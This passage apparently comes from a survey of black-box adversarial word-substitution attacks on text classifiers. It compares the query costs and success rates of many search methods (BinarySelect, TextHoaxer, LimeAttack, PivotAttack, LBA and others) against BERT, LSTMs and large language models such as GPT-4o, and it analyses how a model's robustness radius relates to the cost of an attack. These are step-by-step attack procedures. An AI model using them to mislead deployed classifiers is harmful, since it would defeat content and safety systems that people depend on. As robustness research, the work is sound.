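| Particle swarm | 74.9 | 28,971 | 9.7 |

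Full greedy search raised success by 7.9 percentage points over ranking by masked word, but used more than six times as many queries on average. The beam search of width eight added another 4.1 points and again multiplied the average number of queries by more than six. The genetic search used over five times as many queries as full greedy search and succeeded less often.

The particle swarm's 7.6-point lead over beam search with a width of eight was its largest among the 15 combinations of classifier, texts and substitutes. Its average lead was 1.2 points, and it needed 6.3 times as many queries on average, even with one extreme case left out.

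Full greedy and beam search also changed about half as many words as ranking by masked word. With their extra queries, they therefore find adversarial examples closer to the original text, which give a tighter upper bound on the radius. Not every search that uses many queries has this advantage, since the particle swarm changed more words than ranking did.

The source of substitutes affected success more than the search did. For BERT on Yelp, the best search beat the worst by 17 to 24 points, depending on the list of substitutes. Replacing the embedding with HowNet raised the success rate of every search by 42 to 60 points. Taking the words in random order with HowNet substitutes succeeded on 72.3% of reviews, with an average of 279 queries, while the particle swarm with embedding substitutes succeeded on 47.2%, with an average of 20,279. Because the filters changed along with the lists,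 the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The list of substitutes also determines how much success a search loses by making fewer queries. Against BERT on short film reviews, ranking words by masking each one succeeded on 17.8% of texts with embedding substitutes, while full greedy search succeeded on 20.6%. With HowNet substitutes, the figures were 53.6% and 78.6%. The gap grew from 2.8 to 25 percentage points, so an attacker who tested only embedding substitutes would underestimate how much ranking can lose.

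With HowNet, attacks succeeded more often, but the successful ones needed more queries. The average for full greedy search on Yelp rose from 810 queries to 3,668, probably because more substitutes passed the filters, so each round needed more queries. The two averages also cover different reviews, since the attack with HowNet succeeded on many reviews where the first attack had failed.

### Success within a fixed budget

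Averaging query counts over only the successful attacks can make a better search look worse. Suppose two searches attack the same ten texts. Search X succeeds on five of them after 100 queries each and never succeeds on the others. Search Y succeeds on the same five after 100 queries each, and on three more after 1,000 each. The average is 100 queries for X and about 438 for Y, although Y finds at least as many adversarial examples as X at every query budget.

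The curve of success against budget avoids this problem. Let S(b) be the share of texts on which the search has succeeded within b queries. Every text that is still unsolved after b queries costs one more, so with a budget of B the average number spent per text is

[1 − S(0)] + [1 − S(1)] + … + [1 − S(B − 1)].

If each failure counts as B queries, the full budget, then with a budget of 1,000 both searches spend an average of 550 queries per text. Dividing the total number of queries by the number of successes gives 1,100 queries per adversarial example for X and about 690 for Y. The curve also shows how often each search succeeds with a smaller budget, which no single average can show.

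Yoo and colleagues plotted success against number of queries for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and up to 3,000 on the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, the ranking attacks led at small budgets, and full greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. The genetic and particle-swarm searches lagged behind. At the smallest budgets, changing words in random order worked better than ranking them by masking or deletion, because ranking uses one query per word before the attack changes anything.

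On sentence pairs, which are much shorter, the ranking often used more queries than it saved. With WordNet substitutes, full greedy search succeeded against BERT on 49.6% of pairs with an average of 19 queries, while ranking by masked word succeeded on 47.3% with an average of 30. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking for longer texts when queries or time are limited.

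Query budgets matter because queries cost money and may attract attention. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that 1,000 queries to a commercial text classifier would cost $0.50 to $1. At that price, a successful attack on a Yelp review in the table above would cost $0.12 to $0.23 with ranking by masked word and $14 to $29 with the particle swarm.

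### Finding influential words with fewer queries

Ranking the words of an average IMDB review one at a time takes about 215 queries before the attack replaces any of them. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2025) presents BinarySelect, which deletes each half of the text separately and continues with the half whose deletion lowers the score more. Each halving takes two queries, so finding one word among n takes about 2 log₂ n. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, BinarySelect needed an average of 17.2 queries to find its first word. Because it stores the results of earlier splits, it needed only 57 to find ten, compared with 230.6 for deleting every word separately.

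In 583 of the 1,000 reviews, BinarySelect's first ten words did not include the word that single-word deletion ranked first. This can happen when a strongly favourable word is in the same half as a strongly unfavourable one, because deleting both hardly changes the score.

Ghosh and Rusert report average query counts for all attacks as well as for successful ones, which makes it possible to measure the bias. They attacked BERT on IMDB with WordNet synonyms and at most 15 changes. Dividing the average for all attacks by the success rate gives the number of queries per adversarial example found.

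| Measure | Single-word deletion | BinarySelect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 44.4% | 28.5% | −15.9 points |
| Average queries, successful attacks | 269 | 110 | −59% |
| Average queries, all attacks | 317 | 173 | −45% |
| Queries per adversarial example | 713 | 607 | −15% |

BinarySelect saves queries, but far fewer than the average for successful attacks suggests, because it fails more often and its failed attacks use more queries than its successful ones. Without a limit on the number of changes, it used more queries than the method it replaced. Attacks on DistilBERT took 526 queries on average, compared with 407 for single-word deletion, and were slightly less successful.

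Ghosh and Rusert also calculated what would happen if an attacker knew in advance how many words had to be changed in each text. Using BinarySelect for texts that needed 30 changes or fewer and single-word deletion for the rest would have cut the average to 341 queries. Choosing between the two methods by the classifier's confidence in the original text didn't work, because the average was at least 419 queries.

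Averaging queries over only the successful attacks introduces little bias when nearly every attack succeeds. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) report one search that succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews, averaging 461 queries for successful attacks and 475 for all attacks.

Their Hybrid Select combines the two ways of finding words. It splits the text into a few parts, keeps splitting the most influential one until it is no longer than a tenth of the text, and then switches to single-word deletion. A second version starts by splitting the text into whole sentences. The table compares single-word deletion with this second version on IMDB reviews, with long sentences divided into three. Both methods use WordNet synonyms, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

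| Classifier | Single-word deletion: success (%) | Queries | Sentence-level hybrid: success (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99 | 425 | 98 | 362 |
| DeBERTa | 70 | 303 | 71 | 302 |
| GPT-2 | 90 | 593 | 98 | 443 |
| GPT-Neo | 98 | 462 | 98 | 445 |
| T5 | 99 | 412 | 98 | 368 |
| Llama 3 | 98 | 430 | 97 | 454 |

The hybrid used a quarter fewer queries than single-word deletion on GPT-2 and slightly more on Llama 3. Belde and colleagues report that their best method reduces queries by up to 25.82%, but their example, a drop from 484 queries to 362 on DistilBERT, uses BinarySelect as the baseline. Compared with single-word deletion, the reduction on DistilBERT is 15%.

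Under single-word deletion, attacks on Llama 3 had about the same success rate and needed about as many queries as attacks on DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model. DeBERTa was harder to attack and resisted nearly a third of the attempts. Its average of about 300 queries is the lowest in the table, so it would look like the easiest target by query count alone.

Dynamic Select chooses the number of parts based on a text's length, and finds the best number for each length using separate texts from the same collection. On its own, it used more queries than single-word deletion for five of the six models on IMDB. Combining it with Hybrid Select reduced the average on DistilBERT to 395 queries with 99% success, but the success rate was only 69% on GPT-2 and 73% on GPT-Neo.

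### Ranking without asking the classifier

An attacker can also save queries by using a separate network to estimate which words matter most. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, trained a network with an attention mechanism, which weights each word by its influence on the result. One run of this network scores all the words in a text without querying the target. They trained it on Yelp reviews to attack a classifier of IMDB reviews, and vice versa, because a real attacker may not have the target's training data.

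The attention weight does not take the substitutes into account, so a second step tests them. The program puts every permitted substitute for a word into the text, turns each resulting text into a vector and groups similar vectors by hashing. It draws five random directions and records whether each vector points towards or away from each direction. Texts with the same five results go into the same group. Two vectors at an angle θ fall into the same group with probability (1 − θ/π)⁵, or 75% for an angle of 10 degrees. The program repeats the grouping 15 times with new directions and keeps the version with the fewest groups.

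It then queries one text from each group. If "sluggish", "leisurely" and "unhurried" share a group and "gradual" and "plodding" share another, testing "slow" takes two queries instead of five. It ranks each word by the largest fall in the score multiplied by the word's attention weight.

Maheshwary and colleagues compared the method with four earlier attacks, each time using the earlier attack's own substitutes and filters. On average, the method used 75% fewer queries, and its success rate was less than 2 points lower. The reduction was much larger when the earlier attack used more queries. For BERT on IMDB, the method cut the number of queries from 81,351 to 737 against a particle swarm attack, but only from 1,130 to 750 against Jin and colleagues' attack. On sentence pairs, it cut the latter attack's queries from 113 to 100.

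A test with fixed query budgets gives stronger evidence. With WordNet substitutes and a budget of 1,000 queries for each of 500 IMDB reviews, the method found at least 200 more adversarial examples than the best earlier attack, against both BERT and an LSTM.

In the attack on BERT with IMDB reviews and WordNet substitutes, the full method succeeded on 96.4% of texts with 563 queries and changed 7.5% of the words. Attention alone needed 851 queries and hashing alone 695, both with slightly lower success. Random order needed only 508 queries, but it succeeded on 90.5% of texts and changed 13.3% of the words, so an attack that uses fewer queries can make larger changes to the text as well as succeed less often.

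PARSE, a search designed by Zhan and colleagues, uses more queries than simple ranking to succeed more often. Where the ranking is unstable, it groups words ranked next to each other and looks for the combination of substitutes that lowers the score most. It can also keep several texts at each step, as beam search does. The following results are for a convolutional network on 500 Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes.

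| Search | Success (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by masked word | 91.8 | 221 |
| PARSE, keeping one text | 93.2 | 378 |
| PARSE, keeping eight texts | 96.8 | 1,065 |
| Full greedy | 96.4 | 3,327 |
| Beam of eight | 97.8 | 18,327 |
| Particle swarm | 98.5 | 51,341 |

PARSE matched full greedy search with about a third of the queries. In a separate test on short film reviews, grouping the unstable words raised success by 1.8 to 3.3 points, so part of the advantage over simple ranking comes from keeping several texts. The slowest searches became impractical on long texts. After a week, particle swarm search with substitutes from an embedding had attacked only 168 of the 500 reviews.

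### Reusing earlier queries

The searches described so far start from scratch on each text. An attacker with many texts can use the results from one to shorten the search on the next, since a swap that lowered the score of one film review may well lower the score of another.

Li and Yang trained a simple statistical model on the queries from earlier attacks, including failed ones, to predict which words were worth replacing. They also assumed that useful substitutes tend to lie in the same direction in an embedding. After each successful step, they tried only the substitutes that best matched the direction of the most damaging swap so far.

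Combining this with Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT reduced the average number of queries from 1,134 to 404 on IMDB, from 827 to 471 on Yelp and from 357 to 188 on news, without lowering the success rate. On IMDB, most of the reduction came from predicting the words. Li and Yang also report a thirtyfold reduction for a genetic search, from 6,493 queries to 212, but that comparison is less reliable because they took the first figure from another paper and ran their own variant of the search.

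BufferSearch (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) saves queries when choosing substitutes. It keeps a table of how far each swap has lowered the score. When a word comes up again, it takes the substitute at the edge of the top 30% as a baseline and uses a statistical test to keep only those that have done significantly better. Across nine combinations of classifier and texts, it used 32.6% fewer queries on average than Jin and colleagues' attack, with nearly the same success rate. With small query budgets, it found several times as many adversarial examples as its competitors. The difference disappeared as the budget grew, as expected if the method finds much the same errors sooner.

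Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, did most of the search in advance. They attacked IMDB reviews containing 200 frequent words and recorded which word swaps flipped the label. They then scored each swap by how much it lowered confidence, how often it had worked and how well it preserved meaning, among other things, and compiled one dictionary for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring swaps until the label flips, then restores any words that did not need changing.

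Against BERT, this method succeeded on 98.51% of texts with an average of 29.11 queries. After another 2,000 attacks had refined the scores, it succeeded on 99.70% with an average of 27.49. These averages exclude failed attacks, but so few attacks failed that this hardly affects them.

These figures leave out the queries needed to build the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues estimate that a full dictionary involves about 250,000 scored swaps. If each swap takes at least one query, an attacker who builds the dictionary on the target has to attack more than 3,000 texts before the method uses fewer queries in total than Jin and colleagues' attack in the same experiment. For a single text, it would use far more queries. An attacker can instead build the dictionary on a similar model, where the target's owner sees none of these queries. With a dictionary built this way, the attack succeeded on 97.73%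 of texts with an average of 31.22 queries.

### Figures from different experiments

The next table compares these methods on IMDB reviews, with the earlier attack's figures first in each pair. Some success rates are calculated from the reported accuracy before and after the attack. The figures for BinarySelect cover all attacks.

| Method | Classifier | Earlier attack | Queries | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
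| Attention with hashing | BERT | Jin and colleagues | 1,130 → 750 | 98.8 → 98.4 |
| Li and Yang | BERT | Jin and colleagues | 1,134 → 404 | 84.5 → 84.7 |
| BufferSearch | BERT | Jin and colleagues | 694 → 502 | 87.7 → 87.1 |
| BinarySelect | BERT, up to 15 changes | Single-word deletion | 317 → 173 | 44.4 → 28.5 |
| Sentence-level hybrid | DistilBERT | Single-word deletion | 425 → 362 | 99 → 98 |
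| Reused dictionary | BERT, trained on 1,000 reviews | Jin and colleagues | 107 → 27 | 99.0 → 99.7 |

Four of the rows start from the same attack on nominally the same kind of classifier and text, but the attack's average ranges from 107 to 1,134 queries. This tenfold difference is larger than the reduction in any row, so the second figures cannot be ranked against each other. The experiments used separately trained classifiers and did not all apply the same filters. Maheshwary and colleagues, for example, required a sentence similarity of 0.84.

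107 queries is surprisingly low, about half of what Jin and colleagues' attack needs just to rank the words of an average IMDB review. The texts may have been shorter than full reviews, the ranking may have skipped many words, or the team may have counted queries differently. The classifier was also trained on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to mislead. In that experiment, the dictionary reduced the number of queries by about three quarters. The number of queries an attack with the dictionary would need against the BERT classifiers in the other rows is unknown.

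## Searching when only the label is returned

Without confidence scores, every query inside the robustness region returns the same label. Classifier B has a radius of 2 on the eight-word review, so it returns "favourable" for all 740 neighbours with one or two changes. Each answer rules out one neighbour, but it doesn't show whether "sluggish" brought the review closer to the boundary than "leisurely" did, or whether "slow" was worth changing. The word-weight classifier has a radius of 4, so it returns the same label for all 51,490 neighbours with one to four changes.

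Many score-based attacks begin by ranking words by importance, but this step fails when only the label is returned. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *LimeAttack* that deleting one word hardly ever changes the label, so a deletion test makes every word look equally unimportant.

### Starting outside the region

Most label-only attacks get around this by changing many words at once and then working back towards the original. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, brought the approach to word substitution:

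1. Pick 30% of the positions at random and replace the words there one after another with random synonyms, until the label flips.
2. Put each original word back on its own and note which restorations leave the label wrong.
3. Make these restorations one after another, starting with the one that brings the text closest in meaning to the original. Stop when the next would bring back the correct label.
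4. Use a genetic search to exchange the remaining substitutes for better ones, keeping only texts that the classifier still mislabels.

A separate sentence encoder measures closeness in meaning, so these comparisons require no queries. If the final text has k changes, the radius is at most k − 1.

How tight this upper bound is depends on the order in which the original words are restored. Suppose an attacker has replaced all eight words of the short review with the substitutes that most reduce the word-weight classifier's margin. The margin has fallen by 2.8, and an error needs a fall of more than 2.3. Restoring "honest", "beautifully" or "slow" alone brings back the correct label, so these three must stay replaced. Restoring any one of the other five leaves the error, but the attacker cannot rank these five from the labels. Restoring "plot", "feels" and "acting" leaves an error with five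 changes, which gives the true radius of 4. If the attacker restores "works" first, the fall drops to 2.4, and restoring any other word would bring back the correct label. The search then ends with seven changes and an upper bound of 6.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalculates the order after every restoration and continues until it can restore no more words. For m changed words, this takes at most m(m + 1)/2 queries, or 36 for the short review. The method doesn't stop at the first failure if it can restore other words, but it can still end with seven changes in this example.

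The random start also has to find a text that the classifier mislabels. If each of the short review's words gets a random substitute, the word-weight classifier mislabels only 245 of the 390,625 possible texts, so the attacker needs about 1,600 queries on average. When the classifier returns scores, word ranking needs at most 48 queries. Against classifier B, about five queries are enough.

Real classifiers have mostly resembled B in this respect. In *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022), a random start left BERT correct on between 0.1% and 5.2% of texts, depending on the collection. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that BERT labels more than nine in ten random neighbours correctly for most texts, because even if only 1% of random rewordings are misclassified, 300 attempts find one 95% of the time.

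### Choosing which words to restore or change

Once the label is wrong, the search uses its remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. TextHoaxer represents the difference between the two texts as one vector per word, which points from the original word to its substitute in an embedding space. It shifts the vectors slightly at random, converts the result back into listed synonyms, and replaces words, starting with the largest shift, until the label is wrong. If the new text is closer in meaning to the original, the search moves further in that direction. Penalties on the length of the vectors push small changes back to zero, which restores the original words.

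Some searches use the classifier's labels only to accept or reject a text. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) also learn from them. They observe that altering the original text rarely changes the label, but altering an adversarial example often does, so querying altered adversarial examples can reveal which words matter. TextHacker keeps a table with a weight for every word and substitute. If the label stays wrong after a swap, the new word gains half a point and the old one loses a full point. This lowers the position's total, which marks it as a good place to restore the original word. If the correct label returns, the new word loses half a point and the old one gains a full point, and the search tends to leave the position alone.

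On IMDB reviews with BERT, removing the weight table lowered TextHacker's success rate only from 81.5% to 79.6% but raised the share of words changed from 3.4% to 6.2%. Most of the success therefore came from the random start, and the labels mainly helped TextHacker change fewer words.

LimeAttack searches outwards from the original text. It makes as many copies of the text as there are words, masks random words in each, and collects the labels. Masking removes several words completely, so it can change the label when replacing one word with a synonym would not. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance. If every copy keeps the correct label, the fit can't show which words matter. LimeAttack replaces the most important words first and keeps ten candidate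 texts at each step. A third of them are the most similar to the original, a third the least similar, and the rest random, because always choosing by similarity succeeded less often.

The table shows the success rate of each of these attacks against BERT on short film reviews in three experiments, with the percentage of words changed in brackets.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries, under 25% changed | 100 queries, under 10% changed |
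|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (2020) | about 99 (14.5) | 65.8 (11.4) | 26.6 (5.6) |
| TextHoaxer | about 99 (11.9) | 67.1 (11.1) | 27.0 (5.5) |
| TextHacker | not tested | 73.1 (11.4) | 26.5 (6.5) |
| LimeAttack | not tested | not tested | 29.2 (5.9) |

The success rates in the first column are equal because Ye and colleagues gave every attack the same random start. The rates in the second column are much lower, despite twice the budget. Yu and colleagues counted only examples with fewer than a quarter of the words changed, and they allowed four synonyms per word, compared with 50 in the 2020 attack.

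The limit in the last column is even stricter. In a 20-word review, "under 10%" allows only one changed word, so an attack can succeed only if the radius is 0, however many queries it makes. Yang and colleagues enumerated the swaps, with five substitutes per word, and found that a single swap could flip BERT's label on 20% of short film reviews. Zhu and colleagues allowed 50 substitutes per word, which would raise that figure. The four attacks' success rates are within three points of each other, possibly because they are all close to the highest rate this limit allows. With 1,000 queries, LimeAttack's success rate rose to 39.3%, and replacing words in random order gave 30.1%.

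Zhu and colleagues also attacked language models that classified 100 short film reviews without any training on the task. With 100 queries per review, LimeAttack succeeded on 61% of reviews against GPT-3, 28% against Flan-T5 and 25% against ChatGPT.

### PivotAttack: the words that hold the label in place

LimeAttack gives each word a separate importance, which misses words that matter only in combination. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for a "pivot set", a small group of words that keeps the label stable whatever happens to the others. For a group S, they define the retention precision

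p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when the words in S remain and the others change at random.

For a group of words S, p_S is 1 minus the share of adversarial texts among those that keep S. The aim is to find the smallest group for which p_S is at least 0.85. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone did not reach this threshold, but keeping both "great" and "character" did.

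Estimating p_S for every group would use up the budget, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must find the best one in few plays. Here each candidate group is a machine, and one play is one query:

1. Mask random words in the text a few times. If the label almost never changes, give up on this text.
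2. Form a candidate group from each single word. Query a few texts that keep this word and mask others at random, and record how often the label survives.
3. Calculate upper and lower confidence limits for every group. Spend further queries on the two groups that are hardest to separate, until one is clearly better or the difference is small enough to ignore.
4. If the best group reaches 0.85, stop. Otherwise add each remaining word to it in turn and repeat the comparison.
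5. Replace the words of the pivot set one by one, choosing among 50 similar words the one that best preserves the meaning of the text. If the label still holds and queries remain, continue with the other words.

Steps 2 to 4 may use at most 80% of the budget. Liang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of five collections with 100 queries per text. Besides older classifiers, they tested two small language models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. They tested both models with instructions alone ("zero-shot") and also tested Qwen2.5 after training on each task. The table again gives success rates, with the percentage of words changed in brackets.

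| Texts | Classifier | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | TextHacker | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | LSTM | 50.6 (5.1) | 48.3 (5.0) | 44.9 (5.9) | 42.8 (4.8) |
| Short film reviews | BERT | 47.5 (5.9) | 40.1 (5.8) | 38.5 (6.2) | 37.0 (4.9) |
| Short film reviews | Gemma 3, zero-shot | 62.2 (4.8) | 51.2 (4.9) | 59.6 (5.0) | 53.5 (4.3) |
| Short film reviews | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 44.1 (6.4) | 43.1 (5.3) | 42.8 (6.9) | 41.1 (6.4) |
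| Short film reviews | Qwen2.5, trained | 32.1 (6.4) | 30.0 (5.5) | 29.6 (6.0) | 28.1 (5.4) |
| Yelp reviews | LSTM | 16.8 (1.4) | 11.9 (2.5) | 14.5 (5.9) | 9.5 (2.3) |
| Yelp reviews | BERT | 9.7 (1.0) | 7.2 (2.6) | 7.4 (2.5) | 5.8 (3.4) |
| Yelp reviews | Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8 (0.6) | 38.6 (0.8) | 34.1 (2.1) | 25.5 (2.3) |
| Yelp reviews | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1 (1.0) | 13.5 (2.2) | 14.1 (3.7) | 12.5 (3.1) |
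| Yelp reviews | Qwen2.5, trained | 3.9 (1.6) | 3.7 (2.0) | 3.7 (2.3) | 3.2 (2.5) |

PivotAttack leads in every row, often narrowly. Its successful attacks changed about one word in a short film review and one or two in a Yelp review, which averages 133 words. So within 100 queries it mainly finds texts whose radius is 0 or 1. Training mattered more than the choice of attack. It cut PivotAttack's success rate against Qwen2.5 on Yelp from 16.1% to 3.9%, while accuracy rose from 89.0% to 98.3%.

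On questions from Yahoo, PivotAttack succeeded against the untrained Qwen2.5 on 93.5% of texts. That figure is weak evidence about robustness, because the model assigned only 23.7% of the questions to the correct topic out of ten before the attack. Asking a model to reason step by step gave modest protection. On short film-review sentences, it lowered the attack's success rate against the same model from 53.2% to 46.8%.

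The bandit's formal guarantee is weak at the settings Liang and colleagues use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen group's retention precision is within ε of the best. They set δ to 0.85 and ε to 0.9, so the group is only guaranteed at least a 15% chance of being within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is similarly lenient. If five masked copies all keep the label, the formula puts the retention rate above 96.8%. At the usual 95% confidence, the same result would only put it above 55%.

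Such settings may be unavoidable with 100 queries, and the search still helped. Replacing the pivot set with randomly chosen words lowered success against the LSTM from 50.6% to 46% on short film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. The random version still beat TextHacker on the film reviews, so much of PivotAttack's strength comes from other parts of the method, such as starting from the original text.

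The idea itself also has a gap, because a pivot set is enough to hold the label in place, but another group of words may be enough too. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb" and either word guarantees a favourable label, then "excellent" alone is a pivot set, but replacing it does not change the label while "superb" remains.

### LBA: sampling combinations of positions

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, return to the random start and change what happens afterwards. They object that earlier attacks fix one position after another and never reconsider, as in the example where restoring "works" first blocked every other restoration. LBA (short for "low-query budget hard-label attack") moves through combinations of positions at random, but favours promising ones:

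1. Find an adversarial example by random replacement, restore some original words, and list the positions that are still changed.
2. Pick one of these positions at random and put a random synonym there.
3. Calculate how promising the new text is compared with the current one, without querying the classifier. Accept it with a probability that rises with the result.
4. If the text is rejected, go back to step 2. If it is accepted, query it and continue from there.
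5. Whenever the label is wrong, restore as many original words as possible and add to the count for the positions involved.

The measure in step 3 multiplies two numbers. The first reflects how often changes at the chosen position have appeared in adversarial examples so far, which is the only information LBA uses from the labels. The second rates the quality of the text. Half of this rating depends on how many words have been restored to the original, a quarter on similarity in meaning, and the rest on grammar and on how predictable the wording is under a language model.

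The method adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which draws from distributions too complicated to sample directly. Its theoretical guarantees concern long runs, and a few hundred queries is a short run. LBA also can change words only at the positions listed in step 1. If it starts from the seven-change example in which "works" is back in place, it can never find the error with five changes, because every error within those seven positions requires changing all seven.

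In tests, it nevertheless brought texts much closer to the original than earlier methods did. Guo and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each of four collections and set three query budgets for each collection, based on how many queries Jin and colleagues' attack usually needs. The table covers the smallest and largest budgets for BERT. All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same random start.

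| Texts | Queries | Label-only success (%) | Words changed, LBA (%) | Words changed, TextHoaxer (%) | Success with scores, Jin and colleagues (%) | Words changed, Jin and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7 | 14.0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 94.6 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 73.2 | 14.9 |
| News | 100 | 78.0 | 14.3 | 25.4 | 16.1 | 6.3 |
| News | 300 | 87.7 | 12.7 | 17.7 | 55.9 | 14.4 |
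| Yelp | 200 | 97.1 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 32.2 | 7.7 |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6 | 6.6 | 11.3 | 80.1 | 8.3 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3 | 4.2 | 14.1 | 40.3 | 3.1 |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 75.0 | 5.4 |

On IMDB, LBA's adversarial examples were closer to the original text after 400 queries than TextHoaxer's were after 1,000. LBA's success rate on Yelp is also about ten times PivotAttack's on the same kind of text, but the two rates measure different things. PivotAttack skips candidates with too many changes, while LBA counts a success no matter how many words it changed.

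With 200 queries per Yelp review, the label-only attacks on large language models succeeded on 63.1% of texts with LLaMA 2, 74.7% with Vicuna and 50.7% with GPT-4o. LBA's examples for GPT-4o changed 22.3% of the words, about 34 in an average review, and TextHoaxer's changed 33.1%. An example with 34 changed words shows only that the robustness radius is at most 33. On short film reviews with 50 queries, the success rate against GPT-4o was 71.7%, with 19.8% of the words changed.

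Some of these texts no longer fit their original label. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks". Ten volunteers labelled 50 of its examples from each of two collections, and their labels matched the original on 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the short film reviews. On examples made with the smallest budget, GPT-4o's labels matched the original for 91.9% of the IMDB reviews and 66.2% of the short film reviews. GPT-4o rated only 68.0% of LBA's IMDB reviews and 15.5% of its news texts as fully understandable. LBA scored higher than the other label-only attacks on all of these measures.

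### What hiding the scores is worth

The last table shows that Jin and colleagues' attack uses its queries badly when it has few of them. On an average IMDB review, it uses more than half of its 400 queries to rank words. It also rejects substitutes that are not similar enough, while the random start checks only the part of speech. The table doesn't show that attackers generally do better without scores, since an attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run LBA. With larger budgets and weaker classifiers, the gap between the two attacks nearly closes. Against a convolutional network on short film reviews, 150 queries gave 96.1% with scores and 98.1% without.

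TextHacker's comparison with two score-based population searches has the same weakness. With 2,000 queries per IMDB review, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5%, a particle swarm on 60.3% and a genetic search on 50.9%. But when Yu and colleagues reduced the genetic search's population from 30 texts to 4, its success rate rose from 35.5% to 88.2%, though it changed 9.4% of the words. Population size therefore made more difference than access to scores. On sentence pairs with 500 queries, where a swarm is less wasteful of queries, the swarm's success rate was 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher than TextHacker's.

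These experiments show that hiding scores rarely stops an attacker who may change many words, because random replacement finds an error for most texts within a few hundred queries. Hiding scores does force the attacker to change more words, but better searches have reduced the number of extra words needed. With 400 queries on IMDB reviews, the genetic search of 2020 changed 22.9% of the words, TextHoaxer 14.1% and LBA 4.2%. None of the experiments runs the best available search with and without scores under the same filters, so they don't measure exactly how much hiding scores helps.

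## Does a larger robustness region make attacks more expensive?

In the experiments so far, the cost of an attack varied with the search, the substitutes and the classifier's outputs. It seems natural that the cost should also rise with the size of the robustness region. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each query tests one neighbour, so the attacker needs more queries when errors are rarer.
2. A larger region leaves fewer errors close to the text and pushes the rest out to distances where there are far more neighbours.
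3. The attacker cannot tell in advance which neighbours are errors.
4. A larger region therefore makes the attack more expensive.

This is quite a good description of an attacker who picks neighbours at random. Most attackers don't, and the number of queries they need depends more on how the classifier's output changes from one neighbour to the next.

### Blind search

Suppose a text has M neighbours, the classifier mislabels k of them, and the attacker tests them in random order without repeats. The average number of queries up to and including the first error is

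(M + 1)/(k + 1).

The k errors divide the M − k correctly labelled neighbours into k + 1 runs, counting the run before the first error and the run after the last. By symmetry all the runs have the same average length, (M − k)/(k + 1). Adding one query for the error itself gives the formula.

The formula for the average number of queries in a blind search does not include the distance to the nearest error. The film review and the restaurant review described earlier both have a radius of 2, but blind search over the whole space takes an average of about 840,000 queries to find the film review's single error and 216 to find one of the restaurant review's 7,776. The word-weight classifier has a larger radius, 4, yet finding one of its errors takes about 3,900 queries.

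If the attacker allows at most three changes and there is one error within that limit, M is 7,740 and the attacker needs about 3,870 queries on average to find the error. The error is equally likely to come up at any point in the search, so an attacker limited to 1,000 queries finds it about 13% of the time.

### Errors at a greater distance

The radius matters more to an attacker who wants few changes and so tests the closest neighbours first, because this attacker has to test every neighbour within the radius before reaching an error. With W changeable words and T substitutes for each, there are T(W − r)/(r + 1) times as many neighbours with r + 1 changes as with r. Even in the eight-word review, the number grows steeply at first. If the only error is just outside the radius, raising the radius from 2 to 3 raises the average number of queries from about 4,240 to about 29,600.

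However, the number of neighbours at a given distance does not determine how many of them are errors. Against classifier B, an attacker who skips the closest neighbours and starts with three or more changes finds an error in about five queries. A certificate may even help the attacker by showing which neighbours to skip. The saving is small, though, because only 3% of the eight-word review's neighbours have four or fewer changes.

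The radius rules out a successful attack only when it is at least as large as the number of changes the attacker may make. An attacker limited to four changes cannot succeed against the word-weight classifier, no matter how many queries they make. If the limit is five, an adversarial example exists, but the radius alone does not determine how hard it is to find.

### Search guided by scores

To compare blind and guided search on the same text, suppose the word-weight classifier gives the eight-word review a margin of 1.75 instead of 2.3. Replacing "honest", "beautifully" and "slow" with their worst substitutes lowers the margin by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 1.8, which flips the label. No other combination of up to three changes lowers it by more than 1.7, so this is the only error within three changes.

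An attacker who receives scores can use word ranking instead. If the ranking is right, that takes 1 + 8 + 15 = 24 queries (the original text, eight masked versions and five substitutes for each of three words), compared with 3,870 for blind search. In general, when the effects of the swaps add up and the ranking is right, the cost for a text with radius R is

1 + W + T(R + 1).

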